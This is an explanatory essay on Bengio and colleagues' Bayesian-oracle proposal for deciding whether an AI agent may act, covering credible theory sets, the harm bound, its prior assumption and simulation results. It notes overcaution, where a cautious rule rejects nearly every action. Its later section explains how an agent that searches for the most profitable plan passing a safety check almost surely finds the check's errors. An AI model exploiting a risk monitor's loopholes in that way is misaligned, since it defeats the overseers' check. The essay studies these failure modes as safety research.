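Some AI safety researchers want to use Bayesian uncertainty to decide whether an AI system may act. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, imagine a committee whose members hold different theories of the world, all consistent with the evidence. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote fails if that member is in the minority. It is safe to follow the member who predicts the highest probability of harm, because the true probability can't be higher.

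Since some theories are far less plausible than others, the proposal considers only a "cautious but credible" set. It ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps a theory if its probability is at least a share $\alpha$ of the total for itself and every theory ranked above it. Here $\alpha$ controls caution and is not an error rate. Suppose three theories assess one action:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Predicted chance of harm |
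|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 1% |
| Second | 0.07 | 2% |
| Third | 0.03 | 80% |

The Bayesian average is 3.4%, so a rule that rejects actions above 5% would allow this one. With $\alpha = 0.02$, the set includes the third theory, which makes the set's highest prediction 80%, so the rule rejects the action. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the set excludes the third theory and the rule allows the action.

Bengio and colleagues prove that if $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta$ times the prior probability of the true theory $\tau^*$, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

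$$P(\text{harm} \mid x, \tau^*, D) \le \max_{\tau \in S_\alpha} P(\text{harm} \mid x, \tau, D)$$

for every action and situation $x$, at every time. Here $S_\alpha$ is the set of theories kept and $D$ is the data so far. The key step is that the true theory's posterior probability is unlikely ever to fall far. The chance that it drops below $\delta$ times its prior is at most $\delta$. If its prior is 0.1 and $\delta$ is 5%, its posterior stays at or above 0.005 with at least 95% probability, so any smaller $\alpha$ keeps it in the set.

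The data don't have to be independent or come from an unchanging source, which makes the result attractive for unfamiliar situations. Two theories that have made identical predictions so far, like the sine curve and the polynomial inside the training range, keep the same relative weight however much data arrive. If one of them predicts disaster outside the range, a small enough $\alpha$ ensures that its prediction is still taken into account.

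The assumption about the prior is strong, however. If the true theory has a prior of one in a million, $\alpha$ must be below 0.00000005 for the same 5%, and the set may contain a huge number of strange theories. If its prior is zero, the model is misspecified and the guarantee no longer holds. Nobody can check this prior directly, because the true theory is unknown.

A very small $\alpha$ can also block almost everything, because some theory that fits all the data may predict harm from a harmless action. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem, and it appeared in their simulation, where an agent repeatedly chose among ten options with uncertain rewards and any reward above a certain limit caused an explosion. With a small $\alpha$, the rule prevented most explosions by rejecting nearly every action, while with a large $\alpha$ it rejected few actions and explosions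 were frequent. With intermediate values, it performed much like the ordinary Bayesian average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The simulation had at most 1,024 theories, and the true one was always among them.

### When a search finds the errors

A safety check has to use little enough compute to run on every action. Ten passes through a large model for each candidate action would already take a lot of compute, and the cautious rule also requires a search for a theory that predicts harm. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to estimate the posterior quickly, but that network would itself have to be reliable on unfamiliar inputs.

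Even a check with a low error rate can fail if an agent searches for the best action that passes it. Suppose an agent considers 10,000 plans, of which 100 are dangerous but more profitable than any safe plan. The check approves every safe plan and has a 5% chance of approving each dangerous one. An agent that picks at random among the approved plans chooses a dangerous one about 0.05% of the time. If the check's errors are independent, an agent that picks the most profitable approved plan chooses a dangerous one with probability $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or 99.4%, because it does so whenever at least one is approved.

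Testing the check on randomly chosen plans would not reveal this. A conformal guarantee calibrated on such plans wouldn't apply either, because the search makes the chosen plan unlike the calibration cases. Tests on random inputs can give very different results from tests on inputs chosen to raise a model's confidence. After training on noise, one of Hein and colleagues' image classifiers had low confidence on new noise images but was almost certain about noise altered to raise its confidence.

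In principle, the bound of Bengio and colleagues holds under such a search because it covers every action at once. But it requires the exact posterior, and a practical system would have only an estimate. Bengio and colleagues ask how to stop an agent from learning to exploit loopholes in the risk estimate. The danger is probably greatest when one network rates the plans and also estimates its own uncertainty, since a single error can then make a bad plan look valuable and safe. Separate networks would help only as far as their errors differ. Another option is to search less and choose among plans that resemble ordinary behaviour, which gives up some of the most valuable plans, including safe ones.
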